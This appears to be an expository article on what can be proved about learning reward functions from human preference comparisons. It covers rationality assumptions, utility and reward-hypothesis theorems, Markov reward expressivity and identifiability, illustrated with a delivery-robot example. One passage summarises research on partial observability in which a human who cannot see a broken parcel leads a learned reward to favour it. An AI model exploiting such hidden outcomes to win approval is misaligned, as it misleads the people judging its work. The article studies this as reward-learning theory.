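# What can be proved about learning reward functions from human preferences when the human is assumed to be rational

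## Reward learning and the idealised human it assumes

Reward learning is a set of machine-learning methods that use a person's choices or behaviour to infer a numerical measure of what the person wants. Engineers then train a machine to make that number large. They use these methods because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, for example, but most people can pick the better of two. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the chatbot ChatGPT. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a program fits scores to their answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs.

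Reward learning infers what a person wants from their answers, so it needs a model of how a person with given wants would answer. Theorems about reward learning therefore all assume an idealised person who ranks outcomes correctly, errs in a known random pattern, or acts optimally. What a theorem proves depends heavily on which of these it assumes, and real people resemble each of them only roughly.

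### A robot with three outcomes

A delivery robot has to take a parcel from a depot to a customer. If it takes the footpath, the parcel always arrives late. If it takes the road, the parcel arrives on time in eight runs out of ten and gets broken in the other two. A run therefore has three possible outcomes: on time, late or broken.

The vocabulary for such problems comes from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set it out in full. A state is a situation the robot can be in: at the depot, or at the end of a run with one of the three results. An action is a choice open to it there, and fixed probabilities govern which state follows. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run.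 A reward function gives a number to each step or, in some versions of the theory, to each whole outcome. Suppose the customer's true reward is 3 for a parcel on time, 2 for a late one and 0 for a broken one. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with each later step shrunk by a further factor of γ, a discount rate between 0 and 1:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The robot takes a single step, so here the return is just the reward.

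A policy is a rule that determines which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Always taking the road earns 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 on average. Always taking the footpath earns 2, so the road is the optimal policy. Policy regret is how much less expected true return a policy earns than the best available policy. It is 0.4 for always taking the footpath and 0.2 for a robot that tosses a coin at the depot to choose its route.

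### From comparisons to a reward model to a policy

Now suppose that nobody has written down 3, 2 and 0, and that the customer will only compare runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed how to learn from such comparisons on much larger tasks, simulated robots and Atari video games. Their method runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the current policy acts and produces trajectories. In the second, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips from those trajectories and picks the better clip in each pair. The third fits a neural network, the reward model, to all the answers so far, and the policy learns to maximise the reward model's scores. The contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair, and the agents needed feedback on less than one per cent of their interactions with the environment.

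Fitting scores to answers requires a formula that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who presented it in 1952. For trajectories A and B with returns G(A) and G(B), it sets

P(A chosen over B) = exp(G(A)) / [exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B)))].

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference in returns. The customer in the example would pick on time over late 73 per cent of the time (a gap of 1), late over broken 88 per cent (a gap of 2) and on time over broken 95 per cent (a gap of 3). Mistakes are most common when the options are nearly equal.

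Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each option's reward plus a random disturbance, and picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then the difference between two of them follows the logistic curve, which gives the formula.

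Training uses the formula in reverse to find the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. If the customer picks "on time" over "late" in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(73/27), or about 1. The answers don't determine the overall level of the scores, because adding 5 to all three would leave every probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, therefore treats reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

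The last step is to train the policy using the learned reward. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. Zeng and colleagues give the usual training objective as the expected learned reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from a reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. If a delivery robot starts out equally likely to take either route, with λ = 0.4 and each route scored at its expected reward, the optimal policy takes the road 73 per cent of the time. A smaller λ would bring that figure closer to 100 per cent.

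Reward models trained on comparisons were once central to this work and are now one stage among several. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest version November 2026) divides the training that follows a language model's basic text prediction into three parts: instruction tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the mathematics is right or the code runs. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did most of its reinforcement learning on checkable problems and used preference reward models only in the last stage, to refine general behaviour. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible and reserves learned rewards for things like open-ended helpfulness. Outside chat, *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*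 (2026) uses a reward model trained on human preference pairs to choose among an agent's plans for repairing harm. Such models are now used mainly where no program can check the output and the human's answers are also hard to check.

### What the theorems assume about the person

"The human is rational" bundles together at least five claims.

- The preferences are coherent. They are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the person prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers on time to late and late to broken also prefers on time to broken.
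- The answers are correct. In error-free comparisons the person always names the option with the higher true reward or return.
- The errors follow a known pattern. The person sometimes names the worse option, with a probability that depends on the gap in reward through a curve the learner knows, the link function.
- The demonstrations are rational. A person who acts instead of comparing either takes the best action every time or is Boltzmann-rational, choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where β is a rationality parameter.
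- The view is complete. The person sees everything on which the reward depends.

Coherence is weaker than it may look, and researchers can produce it partly through how they build the data set. The contractors working for Christiano and colleagues could also mark two clips as equally good or decline to compare them. The researchers recorded ties as an even split and left out the refusals, so the data set had no gaps in the ranking, whether or not the contractors' own preferences did.

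The claim about errors covers many curves besides the Bradley–Terry one. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) allows any cumulative probability curve F with F(x) + F(−x) = 1, so that equal options split evenly. A logistic F gives Bradley–Terry, a Gaussian F gives the older Thurstone–Mosteller model, and removing the noise gives error-free comparisons. Christiano and colleagues modified the logistic curve by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice. This lowers the probability that the robot's customer chooses on time over broken from 95 per cent to 91 per cent, and caps it at 95 per cent however large the gap in reward.

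In demonstrations, how often the customer takes the better route depends on β. The two routes differ in value by 0.4, so a Boltzmann-rational customer steering the robot by remote control would take the road about 60 per cent of the time with β = 1 and about 98 per cent of the time with β = 10.

Some of these claims entail others. Answers that are always correct are also coherent, because a ranking by numbers cannot be circular. But coherent answers can be wrong, since a customer who misunderstands the question might consistently rank broken above late. A link function that rises with the gap also assumes an underlying coherent ranking, and the majority answer over many repetitions will match that ranking. Individual answers can differ from it, because the Bradley–Terry model gives every wrong answer some chance of occurring. A theorem about an error-free human therefore does not automatically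 hold for a Bradley–Terry human.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both comparisons and demonstrations as Boltzmann-rational choices from a set of options. In a comparison the set holds two trajectories, and in a demonstration it holds every trajectory the person could have produced. As β grows without limit, both kinds of choice become exact maximisation, so comparisons are error-free and demonstrations are optimal. Someone who is Boltzmann-rational about every set of options therefore satisfies both claims in this limit. Unless we assume that rationality across all sets, neither skill implies the other. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because people can judge some behaviour that they could never demonstrate, such as the motion of a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape.

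The complete view is the easiest of the five assumptions to make without noticing, because using true returns in the Bradley–Terry formula already presupposes it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the person Boltzmann-rational about what they believe happened. If the customer sees only a sealed box and assumes the contents are sound, they value a broken parcel that arrives promptly at 3, the same as an intact one, and prefer it to a late but intact parcel 73 per cent of the time. Nothing is wrong with the customer's reasoning or pattern of errors, but the learned reward is still higher for the broken parcel than for the late one.

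Researchers also haven't settled what a correct answer should measure. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) ask how to define rational preferences. The standard model assumes that people judge a clip by what happened in it, while a rival model assumes that they judge how good the decisions in it were. If a clip stops with the robot halfway along the road, the two models can imply different answers, and the customer's opinion of how well this robot drives may also affect the answer.

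### Why theorists idealise

Researchers in this field recognise that these assumptions don't accurately describe how people behave. Skalse and colleagues write that human demonstrations are "rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational", and Lang and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality false in practice. A learner is misspecified when its model of human behaviour differs from how people actually behave.

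Assuming an idealised human does little to weaken a negative result. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) grant the learner unlimited, noiseless answers "to isolate the impact of preference data as a modality". If training can still fail under those conditions, cleaner or more plentiful data cannot fully solve the problem. Lang and colleagues reason the same way when they call their human model optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. Assuming an idealised human also gives an upper bound on what any algorithm could learn from a given kind of data. The assumption is more limiting for positive results, because a proof that a method succeeds with a perfect labeller does not establish how it performs with an ordinary one.

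### Four kinds of guarantee

A theorem can deliver four quite different things, and discussions of RLHF often run them together.

The most basic thing to prove is that some reward function ranks the options as the person does. This is trivial for a coherent ranking of three outcomes, since rewards of 3, 2 and 0 would reproduce it. It is harder when the person also ranks gambles, or when each step must have its own reward and the rewards must add up. Utility theorems give the conditions under which such a function exists in these cases.

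Identifiability is about how much unlimited data would reveal about a reward function. Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into data. If f(R) = f(R′), no amount of that data can distinguish R from R′. For example, error-free comparisons of the robot's three outcomes fit the scores 3, 2 and 0 as well as 3, 2.7 and 0. A reward function is identifiable up to a class of transformations when those transformations are the only changes that leave the data the same.

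Learnability concerns what can be learned from finite data. Ge and colleagues call a class of reward functions efficiently learnable if a learner can meet any error tolerance ε and failure probability δ using a number of comparisons polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of features. They apply this definition to two targets: predicting the person's preferences on new pairs and recovering the weights in the reward function. A learner can predict the preferences without recovering the weights.

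The last goal is a good policy, which is what the customer cares about. Training on the learned reward should yield low policy regret. This does not require full identification, since the robot would still take the road if the reward model doubled all three of the customer's numbers. Agreement with every answer does not guarantee low regret either. A model that learned 3, 2.7 and 0 would reproduce the customer's ranking, but the robot would choose the footpath, for a regret of 0.4.

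## When rational preferences can be written as a reward function

A representation theorem gives the conditions, called axioms, under which options can be assigned numbers so that a person prefers the options with higher numbers. Weak axioms are enough for preferences over a few outcomes, but preferences over gambles and step-by-step rewards require stronger ones.

### Ranking outcomes

A utility function gives higher numbers to preferred options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that preferences over a finite set of outcomes have a utility function exactly when they are complete and transitive. We can build one by scoring each outcome by how many outcomes, including itself, it is at least as good as. The customer's on-time parcel then scores 3, the late one 2 and the broken one 1, though any other numbers in the same order would also work.

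Counting no longer works when outcomes vary continuously. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that adding a third condition, continuity, guarantees a reward function for a wide class of spaces, including outcomes described by several real-valued measurements. Continuity means that if every outcome in a converging sequence is at least as good as x, then so is the sequence's limit, and the same holds for "at most as good".

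The standard counterexample is a lexicographic preference, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. Suppose a parcel's condition can be any real number from 0 to 1. The customer always prefers the parcel in better condition and considers punctuality only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive but not continuous. The customer prefers late parcels in condition 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on to a punctual parcel in condition 0.5, but prefers that punctual parcel to a late one in condition 0.5.

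No utility function u fits this customer. For each condition x, u(x, on time) must exceed u(x, late), so there is a rational number in the gap between them. Gaps for different values of x cannot overlap, because the customer prefers a parcel in better condition even if it is late. Each real number x between 0 and 1 would therefore need its own rational number, but there are fewer rational numbers than real numbers between 0 and 1. If the robot measures condition to two decimal places, a utility function does exist, because the set of outcomes is then finite.

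### Ranking gambles

The robot's routes are gambles, and an ordering of outcomes is not enough to determine which gamble is better. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern therefore started from preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Their theorem, published with its proof in 1947, assumes four axioms. In these axioms, pA + (1 − p)C means lottery A with probability p and lottery C otherwise.

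- Completeness and transitivity: as before, but now for lotteries as well as outcomes.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then for some p the person is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique up to a positive affine change, which means multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

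The proof constructs the function u, starting with u(on time) = 1 and u(broken) = 0. By continuity, there is some p at which the customer is indifferent between a parcel that is certainly late and a lottery with probability p of on time and 1 − p of broken. We set u(late) = p, so if p is 2/3, then u(late) = 2/3. Independence lets us replace a late parcel with this lottery wherever it occurs, so every gamble is equivalent to a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The footpath is equivalent to a 67 per cent chance of on time and the road to an 80 per cent chance, so the customer prefers the road. Multiplying these utilities by 3 gives the rewards of 3, 2 and 0 used earlier.

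### From whole runs to single steps

When applied to trajectories, the theorem gives one number for each complete run, but reinforcement learning usually needs one for each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask when these per-step numbers exist. The hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

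Splitting a run's utility into per-step rewards is trivial if each reward may depend on the whole past. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can define a step's reward as the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. These rewards add up to the final utility because the other terms cancel. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same cancellation, with each term depending on the sequence so far. Finding a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, is harder.

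For this Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t, say a stop to recharge, in front of two possible futures A and B. The axiom requires the strength of the preference between them to change by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on t but not on A or B. If the stop shrinks the customer's gap between on time and late from 1 to 0.9, it must also shrink the gap between on time and broken from 3 to 2.7. The axiom needs no separate measure of strength, because an indifference between lotteries can express it. Writing t·A for t followed by A, and ~ for indifference:

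[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

When γ(t) = 1, this means that in a fair coin toss between A and B, the person doesn't mind which of the two comes after the recharging stop.

Preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that expected utility represents the preferences and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

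for every step t and later history h. To derive the formula, let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and A be h. Taking expected utilities on both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) leaves u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), and u(t) is the reward for the step. A formal version in the proof assistant Lean accompanies the theorem. Engineers often choose the discount for convenience, but here it is part of what the person wants and can differ from step to step.

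Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had started from memorylessness, a condition that looks weaker. It requires only that a shared past never change which of two futures the person prefers. But it also applies to lotteries L over futures, so u(t·L) and u(L) represent the same preferences, where t is a shared first step. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result, u(t·L) must then be a positive affine transformation of u(L). The constant is the reward for step t, and the multiplier acts as a discount, although it may exceed 1. The table lists this and related axioms by how strongly they restrict the effect of a shared first step, from weakest to strongest.

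| Axiom added to the four | Effect of the same first step on preferences | Utility of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh) | Multiplies every gap by the same positive factor | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference (Bowling and colleagues) | Multiplies every gap by the same factor between 0 and 1 | r(t) + γ(t)u(h) |
| Additivity (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh) | Leaves every gap unchanged | r(t) + u(h) |
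| Path-obliviousness (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh) | Leaves every gap unchanged, and only the start and end states of a run matter | φ(end state) − φ(start state) |

The top two rows overlap, but neither contains the other. Memorylessness rules out a factor of zero, which would make the person indifferent to everything that follows, as at the end of an episode. Path-obliviousness suits chess, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also warn that a plain sum of rewards may describe a person's preferences badly unless those preferences are additive.

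Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar formula earlier from seven axioms. His person ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, because a finished trajectory no longer shows the risks that the agent ran. Besides the usual conditions on lotteries, he assumes that

- actions the agent can never reach don't matter;
- the ranking of plans stays the same before and after the agent commits to an action;
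- changes to a policy in the far future eventually stop mattering.

The resulting discount depends on the state and action and may exceed 1, provided that the future is discounted in the long run.

Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever. The low, middle and high paths are worth 100, 0 and 50, and the agent can jump down but never climb. With a fixed discount of 0.9, rewards that match the values of the high path and the routes with jumps imply values of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which reverses their order. Every other fixed discount below 1 fails in the same way, although the preferences satisfy all seven axioms. Pitis also proves that for any fixed discount below 1, some reward function makes the best policy optimal and gives it the right value. That reward function may still rank the other policies in the wrong order, which matters if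 training never reaches the best one.

Later work has varied the axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) keeps memorylessness but drops continuity, so it allows for a customer who would accept no risk of breakage, however small, to gain punctuality. The reward at each step is then a list of numbers, and the person compares totals by the first number, using later ones only to break ties. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), utility still builds up recursively, but the rules for combining present with future and for weighing risk can depend on the full history. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, emphasise that these theorems also depend on how preference between policies is defined. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better if, from some point on, the person always prefers the distribution of histories it produces.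 Other definitions could change which goals a reward can express.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward can express in a fixed environment. One kind of task is a set of acceptable policies, each of which must earn more reward than every policy outside the set. If only one policy is acceptable, a reward of +1 for each action it would take and −1 for any other is enough, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note. With two acceptable policies, there may be no suitable reward.

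Suppose the robot travels back and forth between the depot and the customer's door, and can take either the road or the footpath each way. The neighbours want it to go out by one route and return by the other, to spread the disturbance, but they don't mind which route it takes first. This is a version of a task that Abel and colleagues compare to the logical function XOR. Let a and b be the rewards for going out by road and by footpath, and c and d the rewards for returning by road and by footpath.

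| Out | Back | Acceptable? | Return from one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Footpath | Yes | a + γd |
| Footpath | Road | Yes | b + γc |
| Road | Road | No | a + γc |
| Footpath | Footpath | No | b + γd |

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of the four rewards can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Shuttling forever multiplies all four returns by the same factor, so it doesn't help. Abel and colleagues prove that changing the discount or the transitions doesn't help either.

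Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to their time axiom. The neighbours prefer to return by footpath if they went out by road, and by road if they went out by footpath. A nonnegative factor γ(t) can shrink or erase a preference, but cannot reverse it.

A reward function can express this task if the robot's state includes the route it took out, because the robot can then receive a reward of 1 for returning by the other route. Whether a task is expressible therefore depends on what the state includes. If a language model's state is the entire text so far, it already includes the full history.

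Tasks like this one are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A linear program can find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both, so a designer needs to know where the agent will operate. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives, tasks sensitive to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

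### Objections to completeness and independence

A familiar defence of transitivity is that someone with circular preferences can be led to pay repeatedly for trades that return them to where they began. Completeness is more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent should be able to compare two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers think that rationality constrains the judgements people make but does not require them to judge every pair of options. Being unable to compare two options also differs from being indifferent between them, because adding a small bonus to one settles the choice for someone who is indifferent but may not for someone who cannot compare them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject incomparable goals.

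One reply identifies preference with choice. People always end up choosing something, so their preferences are automatically complete. This suits economists who study behaviour, but it rules out choosing the option one likes less, which theories of human error need to allow. A more popular reply, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that preferences may have gaps as long as one could fill them without breaking the other axioms. Some utility function then fits every judgement the person does make, but usually so do others. Suppose the customer is sure only that a late parcel is better than a 50 per cent chance of an on-time one (and otherwise a broken one) and worse than a 90 per cent chance. Utilities of 0.67 and 0.85 for a late parcel both fit. The road is worth 0.8, so it is the better choice if late is worth 0.67, and the footpath is better if late is worth 0.85. The customer's judgements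 don't favour either utility, so a learner that fits a single reward has to pick one arbitrarily.

The best-known objection to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* presents it as a direct challenge to the axiom. In the usual version, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. In each choice, the two options share an 89 per cent chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical, so independence forbids this pattern.

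Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining that chance has already decided whether the shared portion applies, but nobody has looked. The person's choice matters only if it doesn't apply, and then the person faces the same two options in both problems and should choose the same way. Another defence counts regret as part of the outcome, so that winning nothing after refusing a certain million is worse than simply winning nothing. That makes the choices consistent, but the reward must now depend on what the person turned down as well as on what happened.

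Bowling and colleagues respond to the wider evidence of human irrationality by separating people's goals from how they pursue them. People can have goals that fit the axioms and still choose badly, so their bad choices don't refute the theorem's assumptions about goals. But reward learning relies only on people's choices and answers, so it would need a way to tell which of them were mistakes.

Limits on risk conflict with independence even when nobody is confused. Suppose the customer wants as many punctual deliveries as possible, subject to at most 10 per cent of parcels breaking. The road breaks 20 per cent, so the customer prefers the footpath. If each option is then mixed equally with the footpath, one mixture is still just the footpath, with no punctual deliveries. The other uses each route half the time, breaks exactly 10 per cent of parcels and delivers 40 per cent on time, so the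 customer prefers it. This reversal violates independence. The coin argument has some force, since a customer who approves the mixture would object to the road if asked after the coin had chosen it. But a customer who cares about the breakage rate over many deliveries can reasonably judge the plan as a whole. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can fall outside their theorem.

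Independence also rules out strictly preferring a random mixture of two options to both of them. But the training objective described earlier, which penalises departures from a reference policy, scored taking the road 73 per cent of the time above always taking it or always taking the other route. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives axioms that characterise entropy-regularised policies, a family that includes this mixed policy.

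## What a perfect ranking leaves undetermined

Suppose the customer's preferences fit a reward function, the customer never makes a mistake when comparing two deliveries, and the learner can ask an unlimited number of questions. The learner then has a complete and correct ranking of the deliveries. Many reward functions produce that same ranking, and some of them would send the robot by the wrong route.

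### Rewards that no data can separate

Skalse and colleagues group together reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. Even with unlimited data, a learner may settle on any function in the true reward's group. For an error-free ranking of the robot's three outcomes, the rewards (3, 2, 0), (3, 2.7, 0) and (100, 1, −7) are in one group, because each ranks "on time" first and "broken" last.

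Any use of the reward also sorts reward functions into groups. If an engineer only wants an optimal policy, two rewards are interchangeable when they have the same optimal policies. As before, f(R) is the data that a reward R would produce. If g(R) is the result the engineer wants from it, the data are sufficient when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂.

A use of the ranking is safe if every reward in the group gives the same result. The ranking of three outcomes is safe for naming the best outcome, since being on time has the highest value under every reward in the group. It is not safe for choosing a route, because (3, 2.7, 0) favours the footpath but not every reward in the group does.

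A better algorithm can't reduce the ambiguity in the data, because anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data itself. Adding a different kind of data can reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each distinguishes some reward functions that the other can't.

They describe the groups by listing the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same. The table shows what each kind of change does to the rewards for on time, late and broken, starting from 3, 2 and 0.

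| Transformation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive linear scaling | Multiplies every reward by the same positive number | (6, 4, 0) |
| Potential shaping | Adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of a run | With Φ(depot) = 5: (−2, −3, −5) |
| S′-redistribution | Moves reward between the possible results of an action but keeps the action's average reward | (2.7, 2, 1.2), which still gives the road an average of 2.4 |
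| Zero-preserving monotonic transformation | Replaces the rewards with any others in the same order, keeping zero at zero | (3, 2.7, 0) |
| Mask | Lets the rewards of a chosen set of steps take any values | Any reward for delivering by air, which this robot cannot do |

Potential shaping is hard to detect because most of what it adds to a run's total reward cancels. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, it adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels, so all runs from the same starting state gain or lose the same amount. If runs can begin in different states, their ranking still stays the same as long as Φ equals the same constant k at every starting state. Skalse and colleagues call this k-initial potential shaping. A run that stops early in state sₙ also keeps the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), so comparing incomplete runs can reveal shaping that comparing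 complete runs would miss.

### What error-free comparisons fix

Skalse and colleagues start with fragments, which are finite stretches of behaviour of any length. They prove an upper and a lower limit on what a perfect ranking of all possible fragments leaves open:

- It always leaves open positive linear scaling and the rewards of impossible steps.
- It never leaves open more than zero-preserving monotonic transformations and the rewards of impossible steps.

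Zero is special because a fragment with no steps has a return of 0. Comparing a single step with this empty fragment shows whether the step's reward is positive, negative or zero.

How much ambiguity remains between these limits depends on the environment. Suppose an agent always stays in one state and has two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice earns 1 + γ, the same as taking the second once. An error-free person reports this tie, which means the second reward must be 1 + γ times the first and leaves only the overall scale undetermined. A single delivery is at the other extreme. The robot earns one reward and then nothing, so the person never compares sums of rewards, and any two positive rewards fit the ranking as long as on-time delivery gets the larger one.

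For full trajectories, which begin in a starting state, Skalse and colleagues prove that a perfect ranking leaves open at least k-initial potential shaping, positive linear scaling and the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach. They note that this bound is not tight, and they leave the exact extent of the ambiguity as an open problem. In some environments, other changes also preserve the ranking, as they do for a single delivery.

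If the person can also rank lotteries over full trajectories by expected return, the same list of changes becomes complete, meaning that k-initial shaping, positive scaling and changes to unreachable steps are the only changes to the reward that preserve all the answers. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result, the answers determine the return up to a positive affine transformation, and Skalse and colleagues show that these reward changes are exactly the ones that transform the return in this way.

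### One ranking, two best actions

The missing information can determine which action is best. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes, s₁, s₂ and s₃, which the person always ranks in that order. Action a leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability, and action b always leads to s₂. Two reward functions can fit every answer perfectly, even though a is better under one and b is better under the other.

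| Reward function | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Expected reward of a | Reward of b | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | b |
| Second | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 | 0 | a |

A learner that chooses the wrong action loses 0.25. A learner that chooses by tossing a fair coin loses 0.125 on average under either reward function, and no other rule guarantees a smaller average loss under both. Asking more questions of the same kind would not help, because the learner already knows all the answers.

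The best action depends on how far s₂ lies above s₃, as a share of the whole distance from s₃ to s₁:

p = [R(s₂) − R(s₃)] / [R(s₁) − R(s₃)].

A gamble that gives s₁ with probability q, and s₃ otherwise, is better than a certain s₂ exactly when q is greater than p. The first reward function has p = 2/3 and the second has p = 1/3, so an even gamble (q = 1/2) is worse than s₂ under the first and better under the second. The ranking implies only that p is between 0 and 1, so it cannot determine whether any such gamble is better than s₂. For the delivery robot, the road is a gamble with q = 0.8. It is better than the footpath under the customer's true rewards, which give p = 2/3, but worse under the rewards (3, 2.7, 0), which give p = 0.9.

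A ranking does settle some choices under uncertainty. A second road with a 90 per cent chance of an on-time parcel and a 10 per cent chance of a broken one would be better than the first road under any rewards that match the ranking. But the ranking alone doesn't settle the choice when one option has both a better chance of the best outcome and a greater risk of the worst.

Wang and colleagues use the example to justify assuming, in their positive results, that the probability of choosing the better option rises at some minimum rate as the gap in reward grows. Error-free answers violate this assumption because the person always chooses the better option, however small the gap. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing data sources. In a fixed environment, exact returns and several kinds of demonstration contain enough information to find an optimal policy, but error-free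 comparisons in general do not.

The same problem arises even without chance, when costs add up over many rounds. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which a player always chooses 1 while an opponent alternates between 0 and 1, so the player's cost alternates between 3 and 0. Any fixed choice y between 0 and 1 would have cost 2 + y and then 1 − y, which also totals 3, so no fixed choice would have done better. Replacing each cost J with exp(J) leaves every comparison between two costs unchanged, but the player's cost over two rounds becomes about 21.1, when always choosing 0 would have cost about 10.1. The player's total loss from not choosing 0 then grows by about 5.5 per round on average for as long as the game continues. A learner that sees only comparisons cannot distinguish these two cases.

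The same issue arises when language models are compared across prompts. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine a model A that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and a model B that improves the wording on two other prompts, with each improvement worth 0.2. Model B is better on two of the three prompts, but model A is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm restricted to error-free comparisons of responses to the same prompt can pick the most preferred model from every set of feasible models, because such comparisons don't show how much a gain on one prompt matters relative to a gain on another.

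The theorem requires limits on which models are feasible. If training could set the response to each prompt independently, the best model would give the top-ranked response every time, and the rankings would be enough to identify it. In practice the prompts share one network, and training keeps it close to its starting point. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This suggests that training improves the fit on some prompts while worsening it on others, although a higher loss on an example doesn't establish that the model's response got worse.

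### When outcomes are certain

If every action has only one possible result, each plan produces one trajectory. The best plan is the one whose trajectory ranks first, and how much better one trajectory is than another doesn't matter. If runs begin in different states, the robot needs only the top-ranked trajectory from each starting state, provided it can choose its behaviour in each state freely.

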